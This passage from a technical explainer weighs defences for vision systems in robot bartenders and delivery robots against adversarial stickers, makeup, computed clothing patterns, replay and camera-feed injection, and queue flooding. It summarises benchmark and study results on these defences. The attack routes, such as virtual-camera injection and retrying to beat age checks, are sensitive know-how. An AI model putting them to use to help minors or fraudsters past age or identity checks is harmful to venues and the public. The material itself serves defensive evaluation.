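| Flips, simple alterations | 98 | 9 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 7 with drawn stubble |
| Flips, computed pattern, no model access | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | None |
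| Flips, computed pattern, full model access | 20 | 7 | 35% | 56% | 6 facing the camera at 1.0 metre |

The robot exceeds the 5% limit for false passes in the unaltered repeat, the simple alterations, and the computed pattern with full model access, so it is not allowed to pour on its age estimate alone. In the unaltered repeat, its decision flipped for only two of 98 people, so a test with more volunteers might bring the upper limit on that rate below 5%. The supplier also has to explain the refusals of wheelchair users and the missed faces behind veils, although both overall rates are within or near what the buyer expected.

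## Defences inside the model and where they stop

In the invented test record, a computed pattern flipped the robot's decision for seven of 20 people when the tester had the model. The supplier could retrain the estimator, clean each image before the estimator processes it, or add software that detects attacks. All of these work against some alterations, but a defence against invisible changes to every pixel may do little against a sticker, and one against stickers may do nothing about eyebrow pencil.

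### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average loss on a collection of photographs. Adversarial training first alters each photograph to make the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

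Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ the correct answer and $\delta$ the perturbation, which may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker's problem is to find the inner maximum, which developers usually approximate with a few steps of projected gradient descent. Unlike retraining on drawn beards, which uses a fixed set of alterations, this method computes new ones as the weights change.

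Suppose a supplier has two possible sets of weights. With the first, age estimates are off by 2 years on ordinary photographs and by up to 15 on altered ones. With the second, the figures are 3 and 6. Ordinary training would produce the first set and adversarial training the second. Customer C, who is 17, could reach an estimate of 32 with the first set but only 23 with the second, which is below the threshold of 25. But the second set adds a year of error for customers who alter nothing, so more adults in their late twenties are sent to the document check.

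Training also takes longer. Each step of the inner attack takes about as much computing as an ordinary update, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much. Shortcuts can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. A small network trained with a shortcut called FreeAT classified 40% of attacked images correctly at a limit of 8/255 and none at 16/255. When trained with the ten-step attack, it classified 47% and 22% correctly. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier who advertises "adversarial training" which method it used and up to what limit.

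### What the best scores mean

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks in July 2026. The table shows the most robust entry for each of two collections. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Collection | Limit per input | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked | Best ordinary network, unaltered |
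|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Both entries date from 2024, the most recent year on the leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 figure in late 2020 was 65.87%, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, so progress between then and 2024 was considerable. Even so, the ImageNet figures imply a flip rate of about 21% for changes that few people would notice.

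The last column overstates the loss in ordinary accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also differ in design from the robust ones and sometimes have more training data. When Bunzel compared ImageNet networks of the same design, the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Neither collection covers age estimation, so a supplier has to measure the loss for its own estimator.

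A customer's sticker might change inputs by 0.5, or about 127/255, which is far above the limits in the table. Robustness falls quickly as the limit rises. At 32/255, the small network trained with the ten-step attack got only 11% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with the 10% a program would get by always giving the same answer.

Even within the limits, robustness figures may be too high, because an image counts as robust whenever the tester's attacks fail on it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced an attack that changes only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, it broke 455 test cases that an earlier set of attacks missed, but missed 263 that the earlier set broke.

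A robust network can also disagree with people about what an image shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because whichever answer a person chose matched exactly one of the two networks. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

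The 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the images provide a better comparison. On these deliberately difficult images, the networks agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An adversarially trained age estimator could likewise make errors that no human bartender would.

### Person detectors and adversarial clothing

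Adversarial training can also use visible patches. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained person detectors on images that combined a faint change to the whole image, limited to 4/255, with a patch placed at random on each of about half the objects, with a limit of up to 64/255. They divided each patch into 64 squares and kept the half with the largest gradients, so that training concentrated on the most vulnerable places.

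They then tested the detectors on patterns not used in training: a square patch like the one by Thys and colleagues, AdvTexture clothing, and AdvCaT clothing, whose patterns resemble ordinary camouflage. For the clothing, they rendered a 3D figure in front of photographed backgrounds. They computed the patterns with full knowledge of each defended detector. The table gives average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false alarms.

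| Detector and training | Square patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, faint changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

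Faster R-CNN improved greatly, and its average precision on one set of unaltered photographs fell only from 96.2% to 95.4%. The paper gives its score against AdvTexture as 60.2% in one place and 63.3% in another. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the version with faint changes only. With patches alone, without the faint changes and the selection of squares, the detector scored only 1.6% against AdvTexture.

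The other two detectors benefited less evenly. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's score against AdvTexture to only 16.8%, so a supplier can't assume the method will work equally well on its own detector. Li and colleagues did not test the YOLO family, because PBCAT starts from a network already trained adversarially on ImageNet, and none was available for YOLO. A maker whose delivery robot runs YOLO would have to do that training first, which takes a lot of compute.

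The physical evidence is limited to four videos supplied by the garments' inventors, in which the defended detector found the wearer in most frames. The inventors had made the clothes earlier, so the patterns were not designed to fool the defended detector. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting usually weaken an attack. That is reasonable for the patterns they tested, but a delivery robot still needs the stopping test with a dummy wearing patterns computed against the robot's own detector.

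### A guarantee from random noise

A defence that has withstood every attack so far may still fail against the next one. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the output. The best-known method is randomised smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

The robot makes many copies of the customer's image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are two answers, "25 or more" and "under 25", and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives the majority answer. The vote then can't change as long as the perturbation is smaller than

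$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If 90% of the cloud gives one answer, the attacker has to move the cloud until less than half of it does. His best case is a flat boundary between the two answers. The centre of the cloud is then 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from that boundary, so he has to move it at least that far.

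With noise of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a 90% vote certifies a radius of

$$R=0.5\times1.28\approx0.64.$$

Now compare a sticker. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and a patch that covers 2% of it changes about 3,011 of them. If each changes by 0.5, the size of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{3{,}011\times0.5^2}\approx27.$$

The change made by the patch is over 40 times the certified radius. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7, which already exceeds that radius. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 noisy copies of the image would certify a radius of only about 2, at 95% confidence. Certifying the patch with a 90% vote would take noise of about 21, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and no face would be recognisable under that much noise.

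A perturbation outside the certified radius may still fail, but the certificate no longer guarantees that it will. The certificate is useful against faint changes to the whole image, which an attacker can make in a file but can hardly make in front of a robot's camera. Randomized smoothing with other kinds of noise can protect against other kinds of change. For example, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapts the method to wrong labels in training data.

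Certification also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the robot estimates that a 30-year-old woman is 22 and nearly every noisy copy of her image gives the same result, the certificate guarantees that she will still be refused after a small change to the image. Classifying 1,000 copies at five milliseconds each also keeps her waiting for five seconds.

### Covering a patch twice

For stickers, a guarantee based on area is more useful than one based on the size of the change. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, provides an area-based guarantee by covering parts of the image with a set of masks, for example 36, arranged so that at least one completely covers a patch of the assumed size wherever it is.

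1. In the first round, the software applies each mask in turn and classifies the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it starts a second round. For each mask that produced a minority answer, it adds every mask in the set as a second cover and classifies the results.
3. If all of these doubly masked images still give the minority answer, the software returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

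Suppose C has a sticker on his cheek that raises his estimated age to 27. With 35 of the masks, enough of the sticker stays visible for the estimator to output "25 or more". The remaining mask hides the sticker, so the output is "under 25". In the second round, the sticker stays hidden whatever else the software covers, so every output is "under 25" and the robot refuses him.

The sticker could also produce a false minority answer, but that answer fails the second round because one of the added masks covers the sticker and restores the true answer. The guarantee therefore holds for an image if the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, a tester has to check 666 masked images, counting single masks as well as pairs. Knowing how the defence works does not help an attacker who is limited to one patch of the assumed size.

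On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reportedly classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and certified 62.1% against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Attacks on the remaining images may still fail, but the defence does not guarantee that they will. These figures are for 1,000 categories of objects, and the defence could do better or worse with a classifier that judges age.

If a face crop shows an area 20 centimetres square, a sticker that covers 2% of it is about 2.8 centimetres square. The software scales every crop to the same size, so the customer's distance from the camera hardly affects this. A larger sticker, or one on each cheek, breaks the assumption. The developer can use larger masks or cover several places at once, but this leaves the estimator less of the face, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

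Makeup across the eyes, lips and jaw falls outside the certificate because a mask that hid all of it would hide most of the face. The AdvSerial clothing covers about 85% of the body, so masking the pattern would also hide the person. Dots on the lens fall outside the certificate too, because they are spread over the whole image. The certificate also applies only to the classifier. If a sticker disturbs the face detector, the crop changes, and the guarantee for the original crop no longer applies.

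Masking can also cause errors for customers near the threshold of 25. The estimator may put a woman at 26 from the full image but at 24 when a mask hides the lines around her eyes. If her estimate stays under 25 wherever a second mask is added, the robot asks for her ID although she has altered nothing. The developer could avoid some of these requests by training the estimator on masked images of faces.

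Delivery robots have fewer options. Certified methods for detectors are slow and so far work only against very small perturbations, according to Li and colleagues' paper on PBCAT.

### Cleaning the image and detecting attacks

Input cleaning is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. General methods blur the image, compress it or add random noise. Others detect a patch, for example by finding regions with unusually irregular detail, and blank or smooth that area. These methods appeal to suppliers because they need little or no retraining.

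Li and colleagues also tested ten such add-ons, including image cleaners, filters inside the network and patch detectors, against attacks adapted to each defence. With the square patch, average precision ranged from 19.3% to 64.4%, and two did worse than the undefended detector's 37.3%. None scored above 6.0% against either kind of clothing. Most of the defences had been designed for patches, which partly explains their failure against clothing. But training with only faint changes, which was not designed for clothing either, scored at least 30% against both kinds.

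Cleaning images can also harm people who wear nothing adversarial. Software that blanks irregular regions may blank a tattoo, a patterned headscarf or a scar, and the estimator then uses only the rest of the face to predict the customer's age.

An attack detector leaves the image alone and raises an alarm, much like the iCub rule that rejects objects unlike anything in the training data. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, studied how accurate a detector has to be to help a robot that finds its position by comparing camera images with stored ones. In their simulation, attacks affected 70% of images when the robot drove at the wrong speed and 10% at the right speed. The robot discarded position estimates that set off the alarm, and after ten alarms it tried both speeds and chose the one with fewer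 alarms.

A detector that caught 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 25% of clean images reduced the average position error by about half. For one recognition method on an indoor route, the average error fell from 0.60 to 0.25 metres. The largest error stayed at 35 metres.

Malone and colleagues simulated these detectors by drawing alarms at random at the chosen rates. This favours the defence, because a real detector is likely to miss the same pattern repeatedly, and an attacker who notices will keep using that pattern. The study is still useful for setting requirements, and it shows that a detector can improve the average result without preventing the worst error.

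The same detector would be much less useful at a bar, where a single false pass matters. In the earlier example of 20 attackers among 10,000 customers, it would catch 15 attackers and flag about 2,495 honest customers, or about 166 for every attacker caught. The navigating robot could tolerate false alarms because it soon had another image, but each flagged customer would have to find a document.

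### How published defences fell

Many defences failed because they made attacks hard to compute without making the classifier robust. Suppose a cleaning step rounds every input value to the nearest tenth. A very small change usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction in which to change the input. The attack fails, but the classifier is as vulnerable as before.

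In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how to get around this. The attacker runs the rounding as usual but computes the gradient as if it weren't there. The resulting direction is approximate but usually good enough, because rounding changes the image so little. If the defence adds random changes instead, the attacker averages over many of them, as in the calculation for the turtle. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on such obstacles, and the new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not depend on this effect.

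Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen defences whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Tramèr and his colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. Each defence needed an attack aimed at its own weak point, which is why a supplier can't replace an adaptive tester with a standard program.

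Standard attack programs expose the weakest defences. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than almost all of the original evaluations had. On the leaderboard in late 2020, four published defences classified 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy under attack was between 0% and 1.35%. An undefended network scored 0% under attack.

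The RobustBench leaderboard generally accepts only defences that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimisation while they classify. Its maintainers say that defences that break these rules often only hinder gradient attacks, but they make an exception for those with a proof of robustness, such as randomised smoothing. The rules make the scores more trustworthy, but a supplier's product that blurs images at random won't be listed.

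Testers have also adopted checks for obstructed gradients. One is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the image, as in the adaptive test described earlier. Accuracy should then fall to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacked classifiers for voting, one such attack left accuracy at 16%, so the researchers concluded that the attack was faulty and looked for a better one. The other check is to compare black-box and white-box attacks. The white-box attack should do at least as well, because the attacker knows more. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that black-box attacks did better against two earlier defences that adjust the network or its input during use. A buyer can ask for the results of both checks without understanding the defence.

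Despite these better habits, the ten add-ons in the PBCAT tests failed against adversarial clothing, even though several date from the 2020s. AutoAttack doesn't help much here because it only makes small changes to whole images.

### What each defence offers a buyer

The last column describes the likely effect on a robot bartender, except for PBCAT, which protects person detectors. None of the studies measured false refusals by an age estimator.

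| Defence | Attack covered | Evidence | Cost | Effect on false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Faint changes to the whole image | 62.12% correct under attack on ImageNet at 4/255 | Slower training, about 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet | Probably more, because ordinary errors increase |
| PBCAT | Patches and patterned clothing | 60.2% and 56.4% average precision against two garments, mostly in simulation | 44 hours of training on eight graphics cards, uneven results across detectors | Not applicable; detection of people in ordinary clothes hardly changes |
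| Randomised smoothing | Any change smaller than the certified radius | Mathematical proof, but the radius is far too small for a sticker | Hundreds or thousands of runs per image | More among adults near the threshold, because noise blurs the face |
| PatchCleanser | One patch of the assumed size | Mathematical proof for 62.1% of ImageNet images | At least one run per mask | More among adults whose estimate depends on a small part of the face |
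| Input cleaning | Patches that the software can find | Failed adaptive tests with clothing | Little or no retraining | More if it blanks scarves, scars or tattoos |
| Attack detector | Attacks that the detector recognises | Simulated benefit for robot navigation | A response to every alarm | Each false alarm sends an honest customer to the document check |

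## Second checks, thresholds and human review

Every defence inside the model works from the same image as the age estimator, so one alteration may defeat both. A document scanner or a human bartender has other information to go on. Suppose that an altered face gets past the estimator 20% of the time and that the second check fails 10% of the time. If the two are independent, 2% of attempts get past both. If the second check fails only on faces that have already fooled the estimator, the figure is 10%. In general,

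$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{first fails})\times P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first failed}).$$

A buyer should ask how well the second check performs on people who have just fooled the first, because suppliers usually measure it only on ordinary people.

### Liveness tests

Liveness tests are meant to distinguish a living face from a picture or a mask. They can be passive, analysing images that the camera takes anyway, or active, requiring the person to do something such as blink or turn their head.

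People do use the tricks these tests are meant to stop. According to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), local government employees in Wenzhou clocked in for absent colleagues by showing an attendance camera printed masks of the colleagues' faces. At a robot bar, customer C could similarly hold up a tablet playing a video of a 40-year-old man.

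Whether that would work depends on the product. Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, tested the age checks that adult websites use in four European countries. Ten of the 15 providers estimated age from a selfie. The researchers pointed the phone's camera at a second screen, which showed photographs, videos, 3D models or faces altered by software. Five of the ten checks accepted at least one of these within three tries, and three of those five accepted everything they were shown.

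Asking for a movement helps only if the software checks that the movement happens. One provider asked users to turn their heads and three asked for a change of expression, yet all four accepted a still photograph. The three always asked for the same expression, so even if they had checked for it, an attacker could easily have prepared a recorded video. Two others flashed random colours on the phone's screen and looked for the reflection on the user's face. Both rejected every video shown on a second screen. A robot could do the same with a lamp beside its camera, though bright daylight would probably hide the reflection.

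Liveness checks don't stop a minor in makeup, because his face is live. A test could look for makeup, but *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) describes realistic disguise makeup as hard to detect and little studied. Existing datasets often contain few people and exaggerated makeup, so a detector trained on them may miss lightly applied eyebrow pencil.

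Liveness tests also reject real people. For *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 paid volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive tests. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine people. In office light, seven of the nine kept the rate below 3% on all three phones. In dim light, at most 20 lux, only one did. One product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in dim light on the phone where it performed worst.

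Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results. It predicts that a typical product that rejects 1.4% of genuine people in office light would reject 5.4% in dim light. Among 1,000 honest customers, that is 54 people instead of 14. The study used phones, not robots, but a hotel bar can be dim in the evening, and a supplier's rejection rate measured in a bright office is a poor guide to performance there. Better lighting at the counter may be the cheapest improvement.

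### Depth, heat and several views

A depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, so even in poor light it stops the simplest presentation attacks, which use a flat photograph or tablet in place of a face. It misses makeup and thin stickers, which hardly change the shape of a face, and it may miss the patterned 3D surfaces that researchers have worn to fool commercial anti-spoofing services.

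A thermal camera records heat, so at the bar it can help to distinguish a warm face from paper. Both it and the depth camera can confirm that there is a face to judge, but they provide no information about whether C is 17 or 30, so they can't correct the classifier's judgement of age.

Delivery robots gain more from a thermal camera, because they only need to know whether someone is there. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a colour camera doesn't hide his body heat. But an attacker can target the thermal camera too. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues fixed insulating patches inside a coat, in positions computed to mislead a thermal person detector whose internals they knew. The coat looked ordinary to the eye. They filmed eight volunteers and counted how often the detector missed them.

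| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Coat with patches placed at random | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Coat with computed positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The random patches, which served as a control, roughly tripled the misses, so ordinary insulated clothing might also make people harder to detect, but the computed positions caused far more misses. Extra viewpoints helped little, since at five metres the computed coat worked more than 77% of the time from every side. It worked less well beyond eight metres and when the wearer crossed his arms, which covered part of the pattern. Zhu and colleagues simulated nine defences, and the best reduced the success rate only from 86% to 75%.

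Even so, a second sensor is worth having. The printed AdvSerial clothes described earlier made a colour camera miss a standing person in about 91% of frames. If a thermal camera misses a person in ordinary clothes in 8% of frames, and the two cameras' misses are independent, both miss him in about 7%. If he also wears the insulated coat, and it works just as well under the printed clothes, the figure rises to about 70%. These are rough estimates from separate experiments, but they show that an attacker has to fool both sensors. Zhu and colleagues list earlier attacks on visible-light and thermal detectors at once, and others on lidar, which measures distance with a laser.

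The control program has to combine the sensors' outputs according to which error would do more harm. A delivery robot should stop if either sensor detects a person. If each sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of approaches, the robot will stop unnecessarily on up to 2% of them, and each stop will delay it by a few seconds. If it stopped only when both sensors detected a person, an attacker could go undetected by fooling either one.

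Combining several views taken over time protects against patterns that work from only one angle. It also averages out some ordinary variation, such as the effect of a smile. It doesn't help against makeup or a sticker on the lens, which look the same from one second to the next, or against a pattern computed to work from many angles, like the one on the turtle.

### An attack that never reached the lens

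All these checks depend on the software receiving what the camera captures. That condition failed in a fraud listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The fraud targeted a face-recognition service that verified users of a government tax system in Shanghai.

Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* lists the steps of the attack in the ATLAS record. The attackers bought personal details and sharp face photographs on an online black market and opened accounts in the victims' names. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with realistic movements, such as blinking. A modified phone then passed the video to the recognition service as if it came from the camera.

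One suspect described the moment of verification in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*: the camera did not start, and the system received the prepared video. The faces in the videos nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, which are the movements that an active liveness test asks for. With the accounts, the group issued fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million. (The summary in the vulnerability database AVID (2023) has the pair collecting $77 million, but the newspaper gives the sum as the value of the invoices, not as money received.)

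AVID files the case under adversarial examples, but it doesn't meet the definition used here, because a human who watched the video might also have believed it. A better classifier would not have helped much. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early version of MITRE's collection, also describes a test in which MITRE's team used a printed patch, computed on a substitute model, to make a commercial face-identification service return a wrong identity of their choice. A more robust classifier could have stopped that attack.

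Replacing the camera feed has become easier. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a newer ATLAS case in which testers at iProov, a biometrics company, combined widely available face-swap tools with virtual-camera software. They got past the liveness checks in a test environment and completed an identity check under a false name. iProov sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them, but Lavermicocca and colleagues found a similar weakness independently. When they fed the video into an emulated phone instead of showing it on a screen, they got past nine of the ten selfie checks, including those of both providers that flashed colours.

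A customer at the bar can't easily replace the feed of a camera bolted into the robot, but he can if the venue lets guests register at home with a selfie, as TendedBar does, because he then uses his own camera. A careful operator would therefore repeat the face check at the machine before the first drink. Built-in cameras aren't completely safe either. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* examined four face-recognition devices of the kind that control doors and found that attackers could misuse them. The operator needs locked housings, authenticated connections between camera and computer, and a log of who has opened the machine. A second sensor protects against a hijacked feed only if its data take a separate route.

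### Documents, phones and staff

A robot that reads the date of birth on an identity document does not have to judge the customer's age from his appearance, so lipstick, stickers and computed patterns all fail. The attacker instead needs a fake document or somebody else's.

Lavermicocca and colleagues submitted deliberately fake-looking driving licences to the eight providers in their study that allowed users to submit documents. Four accepted the fakes, and three of these also failed to notice that the licence was a picture on a laptop screen. All four asked only for the front of the document and didn't require a selfie. The other four, which required both sides or compared the document's photograph with the user's face, accepted none of the fakes. The fakes were crude, so this doesn't show that the other four would catch a good forgery.

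A robot with its own scanner has an advantage over a website because it can require a physical card. It still needs to compare the person's face with the photograph on the card, or a seventeen-year-old can use his older brother's licence. That comparison requires a face recogniser, which reintroduces the risk of impersonation.

A document check can also turn away adults. One French provider rejected the Italian researchers' genuine documents, apparently because it accepts only French ones. A scanner with that restriction would reject many guests in a hotel lobby.

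A digital proof of age on the customer's phone has the same strength and a similar weakness. It doesn't depend on the face, but a friend can lend the phone or share the account. Lavermicocca and colleagues found three providers that let one verified account prove age on several devices. Two others prevented this. One used a passkey, which is a secret key kept on the user's device, and the other required a new face scan at each login. At a bar, the proof should be valid only once, for about a minute, and only at that machine. These limits don't stop an older friend from standing next to the minor and holding out his own phone.

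A member of staff can see the friend, the sticker and the tablet. He is worse than a document at telling 17 from 19.

| Second check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness test | Photographs and screens, many masks | Makeup and stickers on a live face, a replaced camera feed |
| Depth camera | Flat pictures | Makeup, thin stickers, well-shaped masks |
| Thermal camera | Paper faces, clothes that fool only a colour camera | Makeup, insulated clothing with a computed pattern |
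| Several views | Patterns that work from one angle | Makeup, patterns computed for many angles, dots on the lens |
| Identity document | Every alteration of the face, as far as age is concerned | Good forgeries, and borrowed documents if nobody compares the face |
| Proof of age on a phone | The same | Lent phones, shared accounts |
| Member of staff | Visible tricks, a friend who buys for a minor | Minors who look adult, anyone he doesn't look at |

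### A thousand customers

In an invented example, 50 of an evening's 1,000 customers are under 18. Of these minors, 20 alter their appearance and 30 do not.

The first robot has a single threshold. It pours for everyone above it and refuses everyone else. It passes 2% of the unaltered minors and 20% of the altered ones, so on average it serves

$$30\times0.02+20\times0.20=4.6$$

minors. The second robot asks everyone it estimates under 25 for a document. Its false-pass rates are 0.2% and 4%, and it serves

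$$30\times0.002+20\times0.04=0.86,$$

or about 0.9. Nearly all of these have altered their appearance, even though most of the minors haven't.

The improvement burdens adults. If the estimator puts 15% of the 950 adults below 25, about 142 of them must show a document. That is 38 checks on adults for each minor whom the first robot would have served and the second refuses. Without a scanner or a person to check documents, the robot refuses all 142. With a scanner, it refuses about 28 if one in five has no document at hand, as assumed earlier. If an attendant clears 70% of those by looking at them, the number falls to about nine.

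Hanaoka and colleagues call the two sides of this trade-off "ineffectiveness", the rate at which minors pass, and "inconvenience", the rate at which adults face a further check. The second term fits an adult who is carrying a passport better than one who has left it upstairs.

The example favors the second robot in its assumptions about the minors' ages and the quality of the pictures. Its rate of 0.2% for unaltered minors might hold if many of them were 14, but the best software in NIST's August 2025 tests passed 1.9% of seventeen-year-olds at a threshold of 25, and those tests used good photographs. NIST (2026) reports that its webcam pictures from the US border have an average of 38 pixels between the eyes, which is close to the 35 calculated earlier for the robot bar. In NIST's first round in 2024, the best false-pass rate was 13% on the border pictures and 4.7% on the office photographs,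 according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Software has improved since, but at 13% the robot would serve about four of the 30 unaltered minors.

The calculation is also correct only if the document check never fails. About 49 of the 50 minors reach that check. If one in ten of them brings a fake or borrowed document, and the scanner accepts half of these, the check lets through about 2.5 minors, nearly three times as many as the camera does. NIST's figures don't cover the document check, so the operator has to measure its errors separately.

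#### How sure the estimate is

A fixed threshold treats all estimates of 26 alike. Christopher Gaul of Cognitec argued at the workshop that Biometric Update reported on that the number to look at is the probability that the customer is under age, given how uncertain the estimate is. Take two customers, both estimated at 26. The first stands in good light, and the error has a standard deviation of three years. The second stands in a dim corner, and it is six. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the customers, the chance of being under 18 is

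$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{18-26}{3}\right)\approx0.4\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{18-26}{6}\right)\approx9\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The robot could reasonably pour for the first customer and ask the second for a document. This closes off part of the trick of leaning out of the light to get a higher estimate. It offers less protection against a computed pattern, since the software derives its uncertainty from the same image, and an adversarial example can produce a confident error.

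### Limiting the tries

A customer whose chance is 5% on each independent try has a chance of

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx40\%$$

over ten tries, and 14% over three. Retries can therefore undo most of what a second check has gained. If the second robot gave everyone three independent face checks before asking for a document, it would serve about 2.5 minors in the evening instead of 0.9.

Repeated attempts by the same person are only partly independent because his face stays the same. But a minor who changes something each time, such as his hat or the angle of his head, moves closer to the 40%.

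Honest customers also need retries, because they may blink or the robot's arm may block the camera. The robot should therefore repeat the photograph only for faults it can recognise without using the age estimate, such as blur or a missing face, and keep the first usable estimate. A minor can still spoil a photograph on purpose, but he gains little if the robot never shows him the estimate he would have got.

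After a low age estimate, the robot does not repeat the face check for that order, and only a document or a person can change the result. This is better than locking the customer out, because an adult with an unusual face can still get a drink. However, a minor can walk away and place a new order ten minutes later. To recognise him, the robot would have to store his face for the evening, which would turn an age estimator into a face recogniser and add the errors of face recognition. A hotel can instead allow one face estimate per room key, which limits a minor to one attempt for each key he can get.

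### Abstention has victims

Regula, which sells age estimation, says that when software can't calculate a customer's age, the customer often has to go through a slower check. At an unattended bar with no other check, that customer doesn't get served.

Letting a robot abstain can also make its error rate look better than its service. Suppose a bar's robot wrongly refuses 30 of 100 adult women who wear face veils. The supplier adds a rule that makes it abstain when it is unsure, and it now abstains on 40 of the women, including 28 of the 30 it used to refuse. Two errors remain among the 60 it decides, so the published error rate falls from 30% to 3.3%, but the number of women who can't simply order a drink rises from 30 to 42. A buyer should ask for each group's abstention rate, calculated over everyone in the group who came to the bar.

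Robots most often send adults just above the legal age to review, because a threshold of 25 catches most of them. Who else is sent depends on the product, because error rates differ between groups. In NIST's May 2026 results, one algorithm wrongly put 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men below the threshold, according to Biometric Update, and these were among the lowest rates so far. A bar with that software would ask men for ID about twice as often as women. If the same customer fails every night, the venue could let him register once with a document, provided he agrees to have his face stored or accepts a card instead.

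#### Flooding the review

Human review also has limited capacity. In the example, about 142 adults and 49 minors need a check over five hours, or about 38 people an hour. One attendant can handle that if each check takes a minute. But if someone wipes grease across the lens and the robot abstains on all 200 customers an hour, the attendant can still check only 60, so the queue grows by 140 people an hour.

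An attacker can use this to hurt the business or as cover. A tired attendant with a long queue will start to wave people through, which helps a minor in that queue who hasn't altered anything. Ten friends who all order without documents could have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

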